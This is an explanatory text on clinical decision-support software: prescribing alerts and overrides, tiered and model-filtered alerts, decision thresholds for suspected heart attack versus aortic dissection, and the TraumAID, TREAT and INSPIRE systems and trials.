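The same rule helps patients on the ward and harms those in intensive care, even though the combination is equally dangerous for both. A block that nobody could override would lose 80 units in either place, so the rule is worthwhile on the ward only because doctors can override it by telephone. In intensive care, an alert that doctors could dismiss at once would avoid the delay. If they still overrode 80% of the wrong alerts, the alert would do net good as long as they overrode fewer than 64% of the correct ones.

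Doctors on the ward override 74 of the 100 blocks, and 72 of those overrides are right. A rule can therefore be useful even if doctors often override it. Of the 26 blocks that doctors heed, 18 stop a good order. A hospital that checks only the overrides will miss these 18, which do patients twice as much harm as all the delays.

Alert fatigue can reverse the result. If doctors on the ward began overriding 80% of blocks, whether correct or not, the harm prevented would fall from 80 units to 20 and the rule would lose 34 units overall. A new rule can also make people pay less attention to existing ones, a harm the formula leaves out.

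### Matching the alert to the risk

One remedy is to sort alerts into tiers and reserve the firmest response for the most serious risks. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a three-tier system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. The software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024.

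| Tier | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The tiers covered different problems, so how firmly the system responded may not explain all of the difference. Tang and colleagues counted prescriptions stopped rather than injuries prevented. Even so, the reminders achieved so little that the hospital could probably remove most of them.

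The warning tier limited delay by giving pharmacists 30 seconds to respond. If a pharmacist was online, the software sent them the doctor's reason for keeping the prescription, and the prescription went ahead if they did not respond in time. The drawback was that pharmacists reviewed only 1.1% of all flagged prescriptions.

A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units gives better evidence for showing fewer alerts. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues limited drug interaction alerts to high-risk combinations. The units switched to the new system at different times, in random order. Among 9,887 patients, the rate of high-risk combinations fell by 12% after statistical adjustment. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that patients also spent less time in intensive care and that staff more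 often monitored the remaining combinations properly. But four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before, so some of the benefit may have come from introducing alerts rather than from removing irrelevant ones.

Rules can also take more account of the patient. ONC's *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025), a US government safety guide, recommends limiting alerts to the most significant, patient-specific ones. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that clinicians accepted 63% of alerts for patients whose genes make them slower to break down certain painkillers. They accepted 96% when the patient had not used such painkillers before and 40% when the patient had. Previous use may reassure a doctor, but it doesn't prove that the patient can safely take the drug for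 longer.

An alert that offers an alternative gives the doctor an option besides cancelling or overriding, much as OaSiS was meant to suggest a safer drug. Lewkowicz and colleagues describe an economic model of alerts that suggested alternatives to unnecessary antibiotics for respiratory infections. The model projected better health at lower cost over 30 years, but this was not a measured result. However, the blood pressure alert came with orders already selected, and Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor appeared to have prescribed a drug by mistake.

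### Using models to select alerts

Machine-learning models can flag prescriptions that are unusual for a particular patient instead of applying the same rule to everyone. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested one such model, MedGuard, on 438,596 prescriptions. MedGuard produced alerts for only 2.28% of them, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. Some of those acceptances only added a missing diagnosis to the record, which may not have made the treatment safer. The study had no control group.

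*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports on MedAware, another such model, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, and its alerts were five times as relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is probably a rate per alert, and if so, the older rules still led to about 12 times as many changes in total, some of which may have been important. Models can also find problems that rules miss. In a study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's alerts.

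The main objection to filtering alerts is that it may hide a rare but serious one. A long list of trivial alerts can also hide it, because clinicians stop reading. Suppose clinicians act on 20 of every 100 serious alerts in an unfiltered system. If a filter wrongly removes 10 of the 100 but clinicians then act on 40% of the remaining 90, they will act on 36. Filtering is better on those figures, unless the 10 removed alerts include the most dangerous ones.

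The Dutch trial cannot rule this out. Its main outcome was the number of combinations on its high-risk list, so it would not have detected harm from a combination that experts had wrongly left off. A model that learns from doctors' past responses may also hide alerts that they were wrong to ignore, such as the alerts about new allergies that the doctors in Riyadh often overrode inappropriately. Training on pharmacists' judgements or on injuries to patients would be safer, but that information is harder to collect.

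A hospital can also keep the rules and add a model, so that an alert appears if either one flags the prescription. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) found no missed problems in tests of such a system, but each test lasted only one to five days and included few prescriptions that needed changing. A hospital could test a filter for longer by running it in the background while pharmacists checked the alerts it would have hidden. If they checked 300 and found nothing serious, as many as 1% of hidden alerts could still be serious. This check would almost certainly miss an error as rare as spinal vincristine, so a hospital should exempt from filtering the few alerts for errors that would cause such severe harm.

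## Heart attack or aortic dissection: diagnoses that call for opposite treatments

Most prescribing alerts are designed for patients whose diagnosis is already known. When a patient has sudden, severe chest pain, the doctor often doesn't know the cause yet, and a drug that treats one possible cause can kill a patient who has another.

A heart attack usually happens when a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart muscle. Doctors give blood thinners to stop the clot from growing and reopen the artery with a clot-dissolving drug or a thin tube called a catheter. Heart attacks belong to a wider group, acute coronary syndrome, which also includes attacks in which the heart muscle is short of blood but survives.

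Aortic dissection begins with a tear in the inner lining of the aorta, the body's largest artery. Blood then forces the layers of the artery wall apart. A type A dissection involves the part of the aorta just above the heart and normally needs emergency surgery. *Use of Anti-Thrombotic Drugs and In-Hospital Mortality in Acute Aortic Dissection Patients* puts the historical death rate for type A at nearly 1% per hour. A type B dissection is further along the aorta, and doctors usually treat it by lowering blood pressure. Dissection and two related kinds of damage to the aortic wall make up acute aortic syndrome.

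According to *Type-A aortic dissection manifesting as acute inferior myocardial infarction*, clot-dissolving drugs significantly increase deaths among patients with a dissection by causing further rupture and uncontrolled bleeding. *Development and validation of identification models for aortic dissection* warns that the two anti-clotting drugs doctors routinely give early in acute coronary syndrome can also be fatal. *Can FoCUS Speed Up the Management of Acute Coronary Syndrome* cites a retrospective study in which about 20% of type A patients had received such drugs before surgery, and a higher proportion of them died in hospital. The drugs may not explain all the extra deaths. A dissection looks most like a heart attack when it has spread into the heart's arteries, so some of these patients were probably sicker to begin with.

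### How often doctors confuse the two

Acute aortic syndrome is rare. *Decision analytical modelling of strategies for investigating suspected acute aortic syndrome* (Thokala, Goodacre and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of one case in every 980 emergency visits for chest pain not caused by injury.

Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome*, searched the records of 630,275 visits to eight Swedish emergency departments and found 98 new cases of the syndrome. Doctors initially missed 16 of them (16%) and mistook seven of those for acute coronary syndrome. The median time to diagnosis was 19 hours in the missed cases and two hours in the others. Six of the 16 missed patients died within 90 days (38%), compared with 15 of the other 82 (18%), although the difference could be due to chance. *Development and validation of identification models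 for aortic dissection* cites a meta-analysis with a misdiagnosis rate of 33.8%. Older studies tend to report higher rates, probably because CT scanners were less accessible.

The electrical tracing of the heart (ECG) can mislead doctors. Among patients whose aortic dissection doctors missed, seven of the 13 with a usable tracing had changes that usually suggest a heart attack, compared with only 11 of 81 patients whom doctors diagnosed promptly.

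### Five policies for one patient

Clot-dissolving drugs were already standard for a confirmed heart attack when *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* raised the question of whether to give them for a suspected one. Suppose a patient has either a heart attack or a type A dissection. The table shows how many percentage points each of five policies adds to the patient's chance of surviving two months, compared with withholding treatment.

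| Policy | Heart attack | Dissection | Average if 1% have a dissection | Average if 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as a heart attack | +10 | −20 | +9.7 | +7.0 |
| Treat as a dissection | −10 | +30 | −9.6 | −6.0 |
| Give both treatments | −15 | +10 | −14.8 | −12.5 |
| Take only steps safe for both, and scan within an hour | +8 | +29 | +8.2 | +10.1 |
| Withhold treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these numbers are invented. The 30-point gain from treating a dissection comes from Thokala and colleagues, who assume in their model that 80% of type A patients survive two months if diagnosed promptly and 50% if misdiagnosed. Each hour of waiting for the scan subtracts one point for a patient with a dissection, in line with the historical death rate, and two points for a patient with a heart attack. The steps that are safe for both include pain relief, heart monitoring and careful treatment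 of very high blood pressure.

Treating the patient for a dissection would mean operating without a scan, which surgeons almost never do. Giving both treatments is worse, whichever disease the patient has. The heart attack treatment would make the patient bleed during the operation, and a patient with a heart attack would not need the operation.

### How delay changes the best policy

Treating for a heart attack at once is the best policy on average when the chance of dissection is 1%, but scanning first is better at 10%. The probability at which the two policies are equally good depends on how long the scan takes and how much the patient loses by waiting.

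Let p be the probability of dissection and t the delay in hours. A patient with a heart attack loses h points for each hour of delay, and a patient with a dissection loses d. Scanning first costs ht points if the patient has a heart attack. If the patient has a dissection, it gains 50 − dt points, because the patient gets the right treatment (+30) instead of the wrong one (−20) but gets it late. Scanning is better when p(50 − dt) > (1 − p)ht, which rearranges to

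p > ht/(ht + 50 − dt).

With a one-hour delay and the figures above, the threshold is 2/(2 + 49), or 3.9%. A patient whose artery is only partly blocked may lose less by waiting, and a patient in a small hospital may have to travel for the scan.

| Delay for the scan | Threshold if a heart attack patient loses 0.5 points an hour | Threshold if a heart attack patient loses 2 points an hour |
|---|---|---|
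| 30 minutes | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 4 hours | 4.2% | 14.8% |

A rule that suits a hospital with a scanner next to the emergency department could therefore do harm in one that has to send patients elsewhere for a scan. There is also an upper threshold, above which operating at once is better than scanning first. If a patient with a heart attack loses two points an hour, this threshold is about 95% for a one-hour delay and 75% for a four-hour delay.

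Many people with chest pain have neither disease. Blood thinners expose them to some risk of bleeding with no benefit, so including these patients would strengthen the case for waiting.

### Expected value and worst regret

Designers who do not trust any estimate of p could instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best result available for the disease the patient turns out to have.

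| Policy | Regret if heart attack | Regret if dissection |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as a heart attack | 0 | 50 |
| Treat as a dissection | 20 | 0 |
| Give both treatments | 25 | 20 |
| Safe steps and a scan within an hour | 2 | 1 |
| Withhold treatment | 10 | 30 |

Scanning first has a worst regret of only two points, so this method always recommends it. Expected value gives the same answer when the chance of dissection is 10%, but not when it is 1%. At 1%, 990 of 1,000 patients would have heart attacks and ten would have dissections. Scanning everyone first would save about five of the patients with dissections and lose about 20 of those with heart attacks.

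The disagreement gets much worse without a scanner. Treating every patient as a dissection then has the smallest worst-case regret, at 20 points. If the chance of dissection is 1%, then out of 1,000 patients, surgeons would operate on 990 with heart attacks to help ten with dissections. About 190 more people would die than if doctors treated everyone for a heart attack. A designer who compared options by their worst result instead of their worst regret would withhold treatment from everyone, as a veto with no follow-up does.

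Minimising regret makes more sense when nobody can give even a rough range for the probability. Doctors can usually give one, and they only need to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. A designer who gives extra weight to harm caused by a drug can still use the probability. Doubling the 20-point harm, for example, lowers the one-hour threshold from 3.9% to 2.8%.

### When a hedge is worth having

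A hedge can be the best policy only if it gives up little under both diagnoses. Let r₁ be its regret if the patient has a heart attack and r₂ its regret if the patient has a dissection. The wrong treatment has regrets of R₁ (20 points, for treating a heart attack as a dissection) and R₂ (50 points, for the reverse). The hedge's average regret is (1 − p)r₁ + pr₂. It beats treating for a heart attack if this is less than pR₂, and it beats treating for a dissection if it is less than (1 − p)R₁. Some value of p satisfies both conditions only if

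r₁/R₁ + r₂/R₂ < 1.

The sum is 2/20 + 1/50, or 0.12, for the one-hour scan, so scanning is the best policy over a wide range of probabilities. It is 1.1 for withholding treatment and 1.65 for giving both treatments, so neither is the best policy at any probability.

One way to keep the sum low is to combine treatments that do not interfere with each other, as MYCIN did with antibiotics. The main treatments for heart attack and aortic dissection cannot be combined, so the remaining options are steps that are useful for both diseases and tests that quickly tell them apart.

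Blood pressure control is one useful step. Thokala and colleagues assume that 87.4% of type B patients survive two months if doctors diagnose them promptly, but only 74.8% if doctors miss the diagnosis and the patients go without blood pressure control. Steps that halved the hourly losses for both diseases would lower the scanning threshold as much as halving the delay.

Bedside ultrasound is faster than a CT scan. *Can FoCUS Speed Up the Management of Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports that its specificity for type A dissection is 94%, so about 6% of patients without a dissection would test positive. If ten of 1,000 patients had a dissection and ultrasound detected them all, it would also give 59 false positives. A positive result would therefore raise the probability of dissection from 1% to about 14%, which is high enough to justify withholding blood thinners for an hour but far too low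 to justify surgery.

In two of the Swedish cases, doctors who had suspected a heart attack found the dissection while examining the heart's arteries through a catheter. Discovering a dissection this way is dangerous, as both patients had a cardiac arrest.

### Why "if dissection is possible" is a bad rule

A program could veto blood thinners whenever dissection is possible. The veto alone would leave a patient with a heart attack ten points worse off and a patient with a dissection 20 points better off, so its benefits would outweigh its harms only if more than a third of the blocked patients had a dissection. If the program also ordered a scan within an hour, that threshold would fall to 3.9%.

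Even the lower figure is far above the share of patients who have the disease. In the British study that Thokala and colleagues used, 0.26% of emergency patients with possible symptoms had acute aortic syndrome. A rule applied to all of them would affect about 380 patients without the disease for every one with it. Many would not need blood thinners anyway, but those having a heart attack would have to wait for them. Among patients whose doctors were worried enough to order a scan, the share was only 2.95%.

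Doctors can narrow the group with the Aortic Dissection Detection Risk Score. It gives one point for a high-risk condition, such as a known aortic aneurysm, one for pain that is abrupt, severe or tearing, and one for a worrying sign on examination, such as a missing pulse. Doctors can also order a blood test for D-dimer, a substance the body releases as it breaks down clots. Canadian guidelines recommend the test for patients at intermediate risk, European guidelines recommend it for patients at low risk, and the American Heart Association's guidelines do not identify a role for it.

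Thokala and colleagues describe a typical hospital that sees 3,281 patients a year with possible symptoms, eight or nine of whom would have the disease. Their accuracy figures imply the following results.

| Who gets a scan | Scans a year | Cases missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who score 2 or 3 | 275 | 5.0 |
| Patients who score 2 or 3, or who score 1 and have a raised D-dimer | 1,085 | 0.6 |
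| Patients who score 2 or 3, or who have a raised D-dimer | 1,599 | 0.1 |
| Everyone | 3,281 | 0 |

Such a hospital now does about 298 of these scans a year. The rule based on the Canadian guideline, which would send 1,085 patients for scans, was cost-effective in the model, but Thokala and colleagues doubt that hospitals could do that many.

The rule is more useful for patients whose doctors already suspect a dissection. If it is equally accurate in the group that doctors now send for a scan, it would flag about a third of them, and 8% of those flagged would have a dissection, compared with 0.3% of the rest. The one-hour threshold of 3.9% lies between these figures, so a program could withhold blood thinners from flagged patients until the scan and allow the rest to have them immediately. The rule may be less accurate in this group because the doctors have probably already considered much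 of what goes into the score.

*The Role of Biomarkers and Clinical Prediction Tools* reports that the score and D-dimer together have a negative predictive value of over 99%, meaning that more than 99% of the patients they clear do not have the disease. But where only 0.26% of patients have the disease, a doctor who cleared everyone would be right 99.74% of the time, so the reported sensitivity of 98% is more informative.

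Doctors also have to order the D-dimer test for it to help. Schönbeck and colleagues found that the score with D-dimer would have led to a scan in 55 of the 59 patients with enough information (93%), but nine of the 16 missed patients had no D-dimer result. In a small Australian series, *Acute Thoracic Aortic Dissection*, 15 of 25 patients with a dissection scored only 0 or 1, and 12 of those 15 did not have the test. One had a negative result even though ultrasound showed the torn lining. Software could help by prompting doctors to order the test before they give blood thinners.

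A raised D-dimer should not trigger a veto by itself, because it can also come from a clot in the lungs, which doctors treat with blood thinners.

### TraumAID: testing only when the answer matters

TraumAID was an expert system for patients with gunshot and stab wounds to the chest or abdomen. Computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania developed it with John Clarke, a trauma surgeon. Webber, Clarke and colleagues (1990) explain in *TraumAID* that they first listed the available treatments, then the diagnoses that would call for them, and then the findings that would support those diagnoses. They wanted the program to do only as much diagnosis as treatment required.

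*More On Goal-Directed Diagnosis* (Rymon, 1992) formalised this principle. For example, a wound to the right lower back may have damaged the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, and the standard test is a slow and costly CT scan. If the patient already needs abdominal surgery, the surgeon will see any damage during the operation, so TraumAID does not pursue the scan. By the same reasoning, a patient with chest pain and a risk score of 2 or 3 should go straight to a scan, because a normal D-dimer would not remove the need for one.

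The principle can also favour treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain. In a tension pneumothorax, trapped air builds up around a lung and can stop blood from returning to the heart. If an X-ray and a needle test disagree about whether a patient has one, Rymon's version of the program recommends treatment, as doctors would.

The first version of TraumAID had 454 rules and used no certainty factors, because Clarke thought trauma experts reasoned in definite steps to save time. It handled conflicts between procedures with special rules, which would have become unmanageable as the program grew. TraumAID 2.0 therefore had one component that set goals, such as "find out whether the lung has collapsed", and another that planned how to meet them.

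The planner started with the most urgent goals, and among equally urgent ones it put breathing before bleeding. For each goal it chose the most preferred procedure that was safe for the patient and available at the hospital. If this conflicted with something already in the plan, it tried the next best procedure. If nothing fitted, it reported the unmet goal to the doctor, so vetoing a procedure did not hide the underlying problem.

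Webber and colleagues describe a man in stable condition with knife wounds to the left side of the neck and the right side of the chest. He might have a collapsed lung on either side, a damaged artery or an abdominal injury. The planner puts a chest X-ray first because it covers both lungs. A test that washes fluid through the abdomen to look for bleeding comes next, because staff can do it in the emergency room. An X-ray of the artery comes last because it requires moving him.

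The chest X-ray shows a collapsed right lung. The program recommends a chest tube without waiting for the other results, followed by another X-ray to check that the tube is in the right place. Because it revises the plan after each result, it tries to improve only the first two steps.

In an earlier report, also titled *TraumAID*, Webber, Clarke and colleagues (1990) describe a version for medical staff on submarines, who lacked some of the tests. If a patient had a wound to the lower abdomen and blood in the urine, the program assumed the bladder was injured and recommended urgent evacuation. This default was meant to be safe, but unlike a veto, it prompted action.

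### How well TraumAID worked

In an early test on ten chest injuries, judges compared TraumAID's plans with those of three senior trainee surgeons. They preferred the program's plan in 20 comparisons and the trainee's in seven. They found all of the program's plans acceptable but rejected four of the trainees' plans.

*Computer‐generated trauma management plans* (Clarke, Hayward and colleagues, 2002) reports a larger evaluation at a trauma centre. Over 15 months, 97 consecutive patients had injuries that the program covered. The trainees in charge consulted it for 40 of them and changed their evaluation, diagnosis or treatment in five cases. The judges considered none of these changes an error.

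Three trauma surgeons then compared the program's plans with the actual care without knowing which was which. For 31 patients the surgeons had treated, they preferred TraumAID's plan 25 times and their own care six times. Two of the 97 patients had poor outcomes that better care might have avoided, and the surgeons found the program's plans acceptable for both.

This is strong evidence that TraumAID's plans were good, but weaker evidence that the program helped patients, because there was no control group and the trainees changed their care for only about one patient in 20.

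Doctors also ordered many actions that TraumAID would not have. Gertner and Webber (1996), in *Reasoning about plans for effective communication of decision support*, examined 584 actions in 97 cases, probably the same ones, and found that 234 (40%) were not in TraumAID's plan when doctors ordered them. TraumaTIQ, a program designed to infer the reasons for doctors' orders, could not link nearly 150 of these to any goal that was relevant or might soon become so. Many were broad tests that can reveal several conditions. Some may have been unnecessary, but others may have had a purpose that the program could not represent. A system that tests only for listed treatment needs can miss problems that are not on the list.

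### Several injuries or rival explanations

The man with two knife wounds could have both a collapsed lung and a damaged artery. Finding the collapsed lung would not make the damaged artery less likely, and if he had both, he would need full treatment for each. TraumAID's main task was to order the treatments sensibly and avoid conflicts between them.

When two diseases are rival explanations of one illness, evidence for one counts against the other. Even if each has a 40% chance, the patient cannot have both, so treating for both means that at least one treatment is unnecessary. By contrast, two independent injuries that each have a 40% chance have a 16% chance of occurring together. MYCIN did not need to distinguish rival diagnoses from independent ones, because treating an infection that the patient did not have usually did little harm.

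A program for chest pain needs to allow for patients who have both a heart attack and an aortic dissection, since a dissection can block one of the heart's arteries and cause a heart attack. *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* describes an early program, PIP, that treated all diseases as competing diagnoses unless it had a recorded link between them. Without such a link, a program like PIP would take signs of a heart attack as evidence against a dissection.

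Clot-dissolving drugs are still dangerous for these patients, because the torn aorta is blocking the artery. The program should therefore compare "heart attack without dissection" with "dissection, with or without a heart attack", which are mutually exclusive and call for different treatments.

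## TREAT and INSPIRE: limiting broad antibiotic treatment

MYCIN could cover several suspected infections at once because an unnecessary antibiotic usually did the patient little immediate harm. But it can also do harm later, including to other people. Two later projects tried to account for this harm in the choice of empirical treatment. TREAT, a program developed by researchers in Israel and Denmark, weighed each antibiotic's benefits against its drawbacks. INSPIRE, a series of trials in US hospitals, used on-screen prompts to steer doctors away from broad antibiotics for patients who were unlikely to need them.

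### The costs of covering too much

A broad-spectrum antibiotic acts against many kinds of bacteria, including harmless ones that live in the gut. *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* lists kidney damage, disruption of gut bacteria and infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea, among the harms of overuse. Gohil, Septimus and colleagues write in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* that even a short course can make a patient more prone to another urinary infection or a later infection with resistant bacteria.

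Resistance also harms people who never took the drug. An antibiotic kills the bacteria that are sensitive to it and leaves the resistant ones to multiply and spread. According to *An optimization model for antibiotic use* (Massad, Burattini and Coutinho, 2008), less treatment leads to fewer resistant infections but more deaths from infections that doctors could have cured.

Doctors can easily overlook the harms of broad treatment because they rarely see them. If a patient gets worse because the first antibiotic did not work, the doctor finds out within days and may get the blame. If a broad antibiotic leads to a *C. difficile* infection a month later, a different doctor may treat it. If it helps a resistant strain spread, nobody is likely to trace the next patient's infection back to that prescription.

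Abdominal infections give doctors further reasons to hedge. Gohil, Septimus and colleagues note in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* that the gut normally contains many potentially harmful bacteria and that laboratory samples do not reveal all of them. Scans and procedures also take time, and the patient may be very ill. Presenting the same research, Gohil (2024) reported that fewer than 2% of about 200,000 patients with abdominal infections had resistant bacteria. Yet nearly half of the patients in the later trial received broad antibiotics before the prompts began.

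### How TREAT chose an antibiotic

Leibovici, Shraga and Andreassen (1999), two of whom helped develop TREAT, set out its underlying idea in *How do you choose antibiotic treatment?*, published in the *BMJ*. They used the example of a patient with urosepsis, a severe infection that starts in the urinary tract, to argue that doctors should compare the benefits and drawbacks of each drug. TREAT made this comparison in four steps.

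1. **Find the likely infection.** The doctor enters the patient's history, symptoms and test results. A causal probabilistic network then estimates the probability of each site of infection. This is a belief network whose links run from causes to effects, such as from pneumonia to a cough, and the program reasons backwards from the effects it can observe.
2. **Find the likely organism.** The network estimates which bacteria could be responsible, using local figures for how common each one is.
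3. **Estimate coverage.** Local resistance figures give the probability that each antibiotic, or combination, will work against the patient's infection.
4. **Compare benefits and costs.** The program estimates the benefit of effective treatment and subtracts the price of the drug, the expected harm from side effects and a charge for future resistance. It recommends the treatment with the highest net benefit.

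MYCIN's rules could also favour saving a drug for more serious diseases, but TREAT assigned a monetary cost to using it. The invented example below compares two drugs for a patient with a urinary infection. All values are in euros, and effective treatment is worth 20,000.

| | Narrow drug | Broad drug |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the drug works | 90% | 96% |
| Expected benefit | 18,000 | 19,200 |
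| Price and side effects | 200 | 500 |
| Net benefit without the resistance charge | 17,800 | 18,700 |
| Resistance charge | 100 | 1,200 |
| Net benefit with the resistance charge | 17,700 | 17,500 |

The broad drug is better by 900 before the resistance charge is included, but the narrow drug is better by 200 afterwards. The broad drug raises the chance of effective treatment by six percentage points. Because it costs 1,400 more in total, it would have to raise that chance by more than 1,400/20,000, or seven percentage points, to be worth using.

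If the patient is much sicker and effective treatment is worth 60,000, the extra six percentage points are worth 3,600, and the broad drug is better by 2,200 after the resistance charge. The break-even point falls to about 2.3 percentage points. TREAT can therefore recommend a narrow drug for a mild infection and a broad one for a severe infection, even if the likely bacteria are the same.

In the first case, the program recommends the narrow drug to protect other people, even though the patient would be better off with the broad one. A doctor may feel that this breaks a duty to the patient. One reply is that each patient also benefits when doctors show restraint with everyone else, because antibiotics then keep working. This is less persuasive for a patient who may die of the current infection, so a hospital should at least decide openly how high to set the charge. The right figure is very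 uncertain because it depends on how much resistance one prescription causes and how much harm that resistance will do.

The charge rises with the range of bacteria a drug covers. *Choosing wisely antibiotic treatment to reduce futile therapy* reports an average charge of $920 for doctors' prescriptions and $346 for TREAT's recommendations. TREAT was designed to keep this charge low, so the comparison shows how much narrower its choices were, not whether patients did better on them.

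### TREAT's trial and its failure in routine use

Paul, Andreassen and colleagues reported TREAT's main evaluation in the *Journal of Antimicrobial Chemotherapy* in 2006. They first compared the program's recommendations with doctors' prescriptions for 1,203 patients in Israel, Germany and Italy. Among patients with a confirmed infection, TREAT chose a suitable antibiotic 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the doctors. A treatment counted as suitable if it worked against the bacteria that the laboratory later found.

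They then ran a cluster-randomised trial with 2,326 patients, in which only some hospital wards used TREAT. Randomising whole wards made it less likely that doctors would apply what they had learned from the program to patients in the comparison group. On the TREAT wards, 73% of patients with a confirmed infection received suitable empirical treatment, compared with 64% on the other wards. Leibovici, Kariv and Paul (2013), in *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT*, add that patients on the TREAT wards had shorter hospital stays and received fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics.

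Doctors on the TREAT wards therefore missed fewer infections while hedging less. A broad antibiotic can still miss the organism responsible, so better estimates of the likely organism can lead to a drug that is both narrower and more effective. However, the trial was too small to show whether TREAT reduced deaths within a month.

Beilinson Hospital in Israel installed TREAT in its medical departments in 2015, and Rambam Hospital followed in 2017. In *The impact of a decision support treatment for antibiotic decisions on appropriateness*, Leibovici, Paul and colleagues compared patients before and after the installation. Suitable treatment improved by 24% to 51% and the death rate fell by 12%. But doctors gradually stopped using the program almost entirely, and the hospitals discontinued it. Because the study had no comparison group and doctors were abandoning the program, it is hard to tell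 how much of the improvement was due to TREAT.

Leibovici and colleagues concluded that TREAT had failed with its users. They recommended building such a program into the patient's electronic record, so that doctors could enter data and prescribe in one place. They also recommended making it feel instantaneous, and wanted it to help with doses.

### How the INSPIRE prompts worked

The INSPIRE trials added prompts to the ordering software that doctors already used in hospitals run by HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital system in the United States. Gohil, Septimus and colleagues describe the first version in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*. When a doctor ordered a broad antibiotic for a pneumonia patient in the first three days of the hospital stay, the software estimated the risk that the patient had an organism requiring that drug. If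 the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a narrower antibiotic, and the doctor could switch to ceftriaxone with one click.

For an order of vancomycin, the software estimated the risk of methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), which many common antibiotics cannot treat, and for cefepime, it estimated the risk of *Pseudomonas*. The researchers had built the models from the records of 199,903 patients with pneumonia, using more than 50 variables such as previous infections, recent antibiotics and how often each hospital found resistant bacteria.

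Doctors could decline the prompt and order the broad antibiotic anyway, so it was a soft stop rather than a veto. The prompt also left most of the hedge in place, because ceftriaxone still covers many of the usual causes of pneumonia. In effect, it set a minimum probability for an organism to be worth covering.

An expert panel chose the 10% limit. Under the treatment threshold H/(H + B), that figure is right if the benefit of covering a resistant organism from the start (B) is nine times the harm of an unnecessary broad antibiotic (H). For a patient with a severe infection, the ratio might be 50 to one, which would lower the threshold to about 2%. TREAT could make this adjustment because it assigned a higher value to effective treatment in sicker patients. INSPIRE used the same threshold for everyone in a trial but excluded patients in intensive care.

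### Results for pneumonia and urinary infections

The first two trials ran at the same time in 59 hospitals. The researchers randomised 29 to use the prompts, along with staff education and feedback on prescribing, and 30 to continue their usual efforts to reduce unnecessary antibiotics. They compared an 18-month period before the change with a 15-month period after it.

The pneumonia trial covered 96,451 patients. In the hospitals with prompts, use of broad antibiotics in the first three days fell from 614 to 429 days of treatment per 1,000 patient days, counting each drug separately. In the other hospitals, it fell from 633 to 615. After adjustment for the grouping of patients by hospital, the prompts and accompanying measures reduced use by 28.4% (95% confidence interval 22.2% to 34.1%).

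The urinary infection trial covered 127,403 patients, and use of broad antibiotics fell by 17.4% (11.2% to 23.2%). In both trials, time to intensive care transfer and length of hospital stay did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Doctors rarely changed an order when they saw the prompt. In the pneumonia trial, the software showed it for 4,718 patients, and doctors switched to a narrower antibiotic for 591 of them (12.5%). These switches account for only about a fifth of the difference between the groups in how many patients received a broad antibiotic. Most of the difference arose because doctors in the hospitals with prompts were less likely to order a broad antibiotic in the first place (26.1% of patients, compared with 35.5% in the other hospitals).

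Doctors may have learned from earlier prompts that resistant organisms were rarer than they had thought. The education and feedback may also have changed their habits, and the trial cannot separate these effects. Gohil and colleagues think the prompt played a large part because prescribing changed quickly, whereas education usually takes longer to work.

Doctors gave pneumonia as the reason for prescribing the antibiotic in about 80% of patients in both groups, so there is little sign that they avoided the prompt by entering a different reason.

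A hard stop would have pushed the remaining 4,127 patients towards narrower treatment as well. If they were typical of low-risk patients, fewer than 2%, or about 80 people, had an organism that needed a broad antibiotic. But these patients may not have been typical, because the software used only HCA's own records. A doctor might have known, for example, that another hospital had found MRSA in the patient the month before. Allowing doctors to decline the prompt let them act on information the software lacked.

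### Abdominal and skin infections

Two further trials, also run together, compared 2019 with 2023 in 92 hospitals. In the abdominal infection trial, which had 198,480 patients, the share who received any broad antibiotic in the first three days fell from 47.8% to 37.6% in the hospitals with prompts and rose from 48.2% to 50.5% in the others. Total use fell by 35% relative to the comparison hospitals, the largest reduction of the four trials. The other trial, reported by Gohil, Septimus and colleagues in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue*, found a reduction of 28%, according to CIDRAP News' *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*.

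The first choice of antibiotic often determined later treatment. *INSPIRE Sees Sustained Reductions in Use of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory, 2025) reports that, in a follow-up analysis, 65% to 84% of the early reduction in extended-spectrum antibiotic use lasted for the rest of the hospital stay. Doctors often don't narrow the treatment once the laboratory results arrive, so the initial hedge has greater drawbacks than it seems to.

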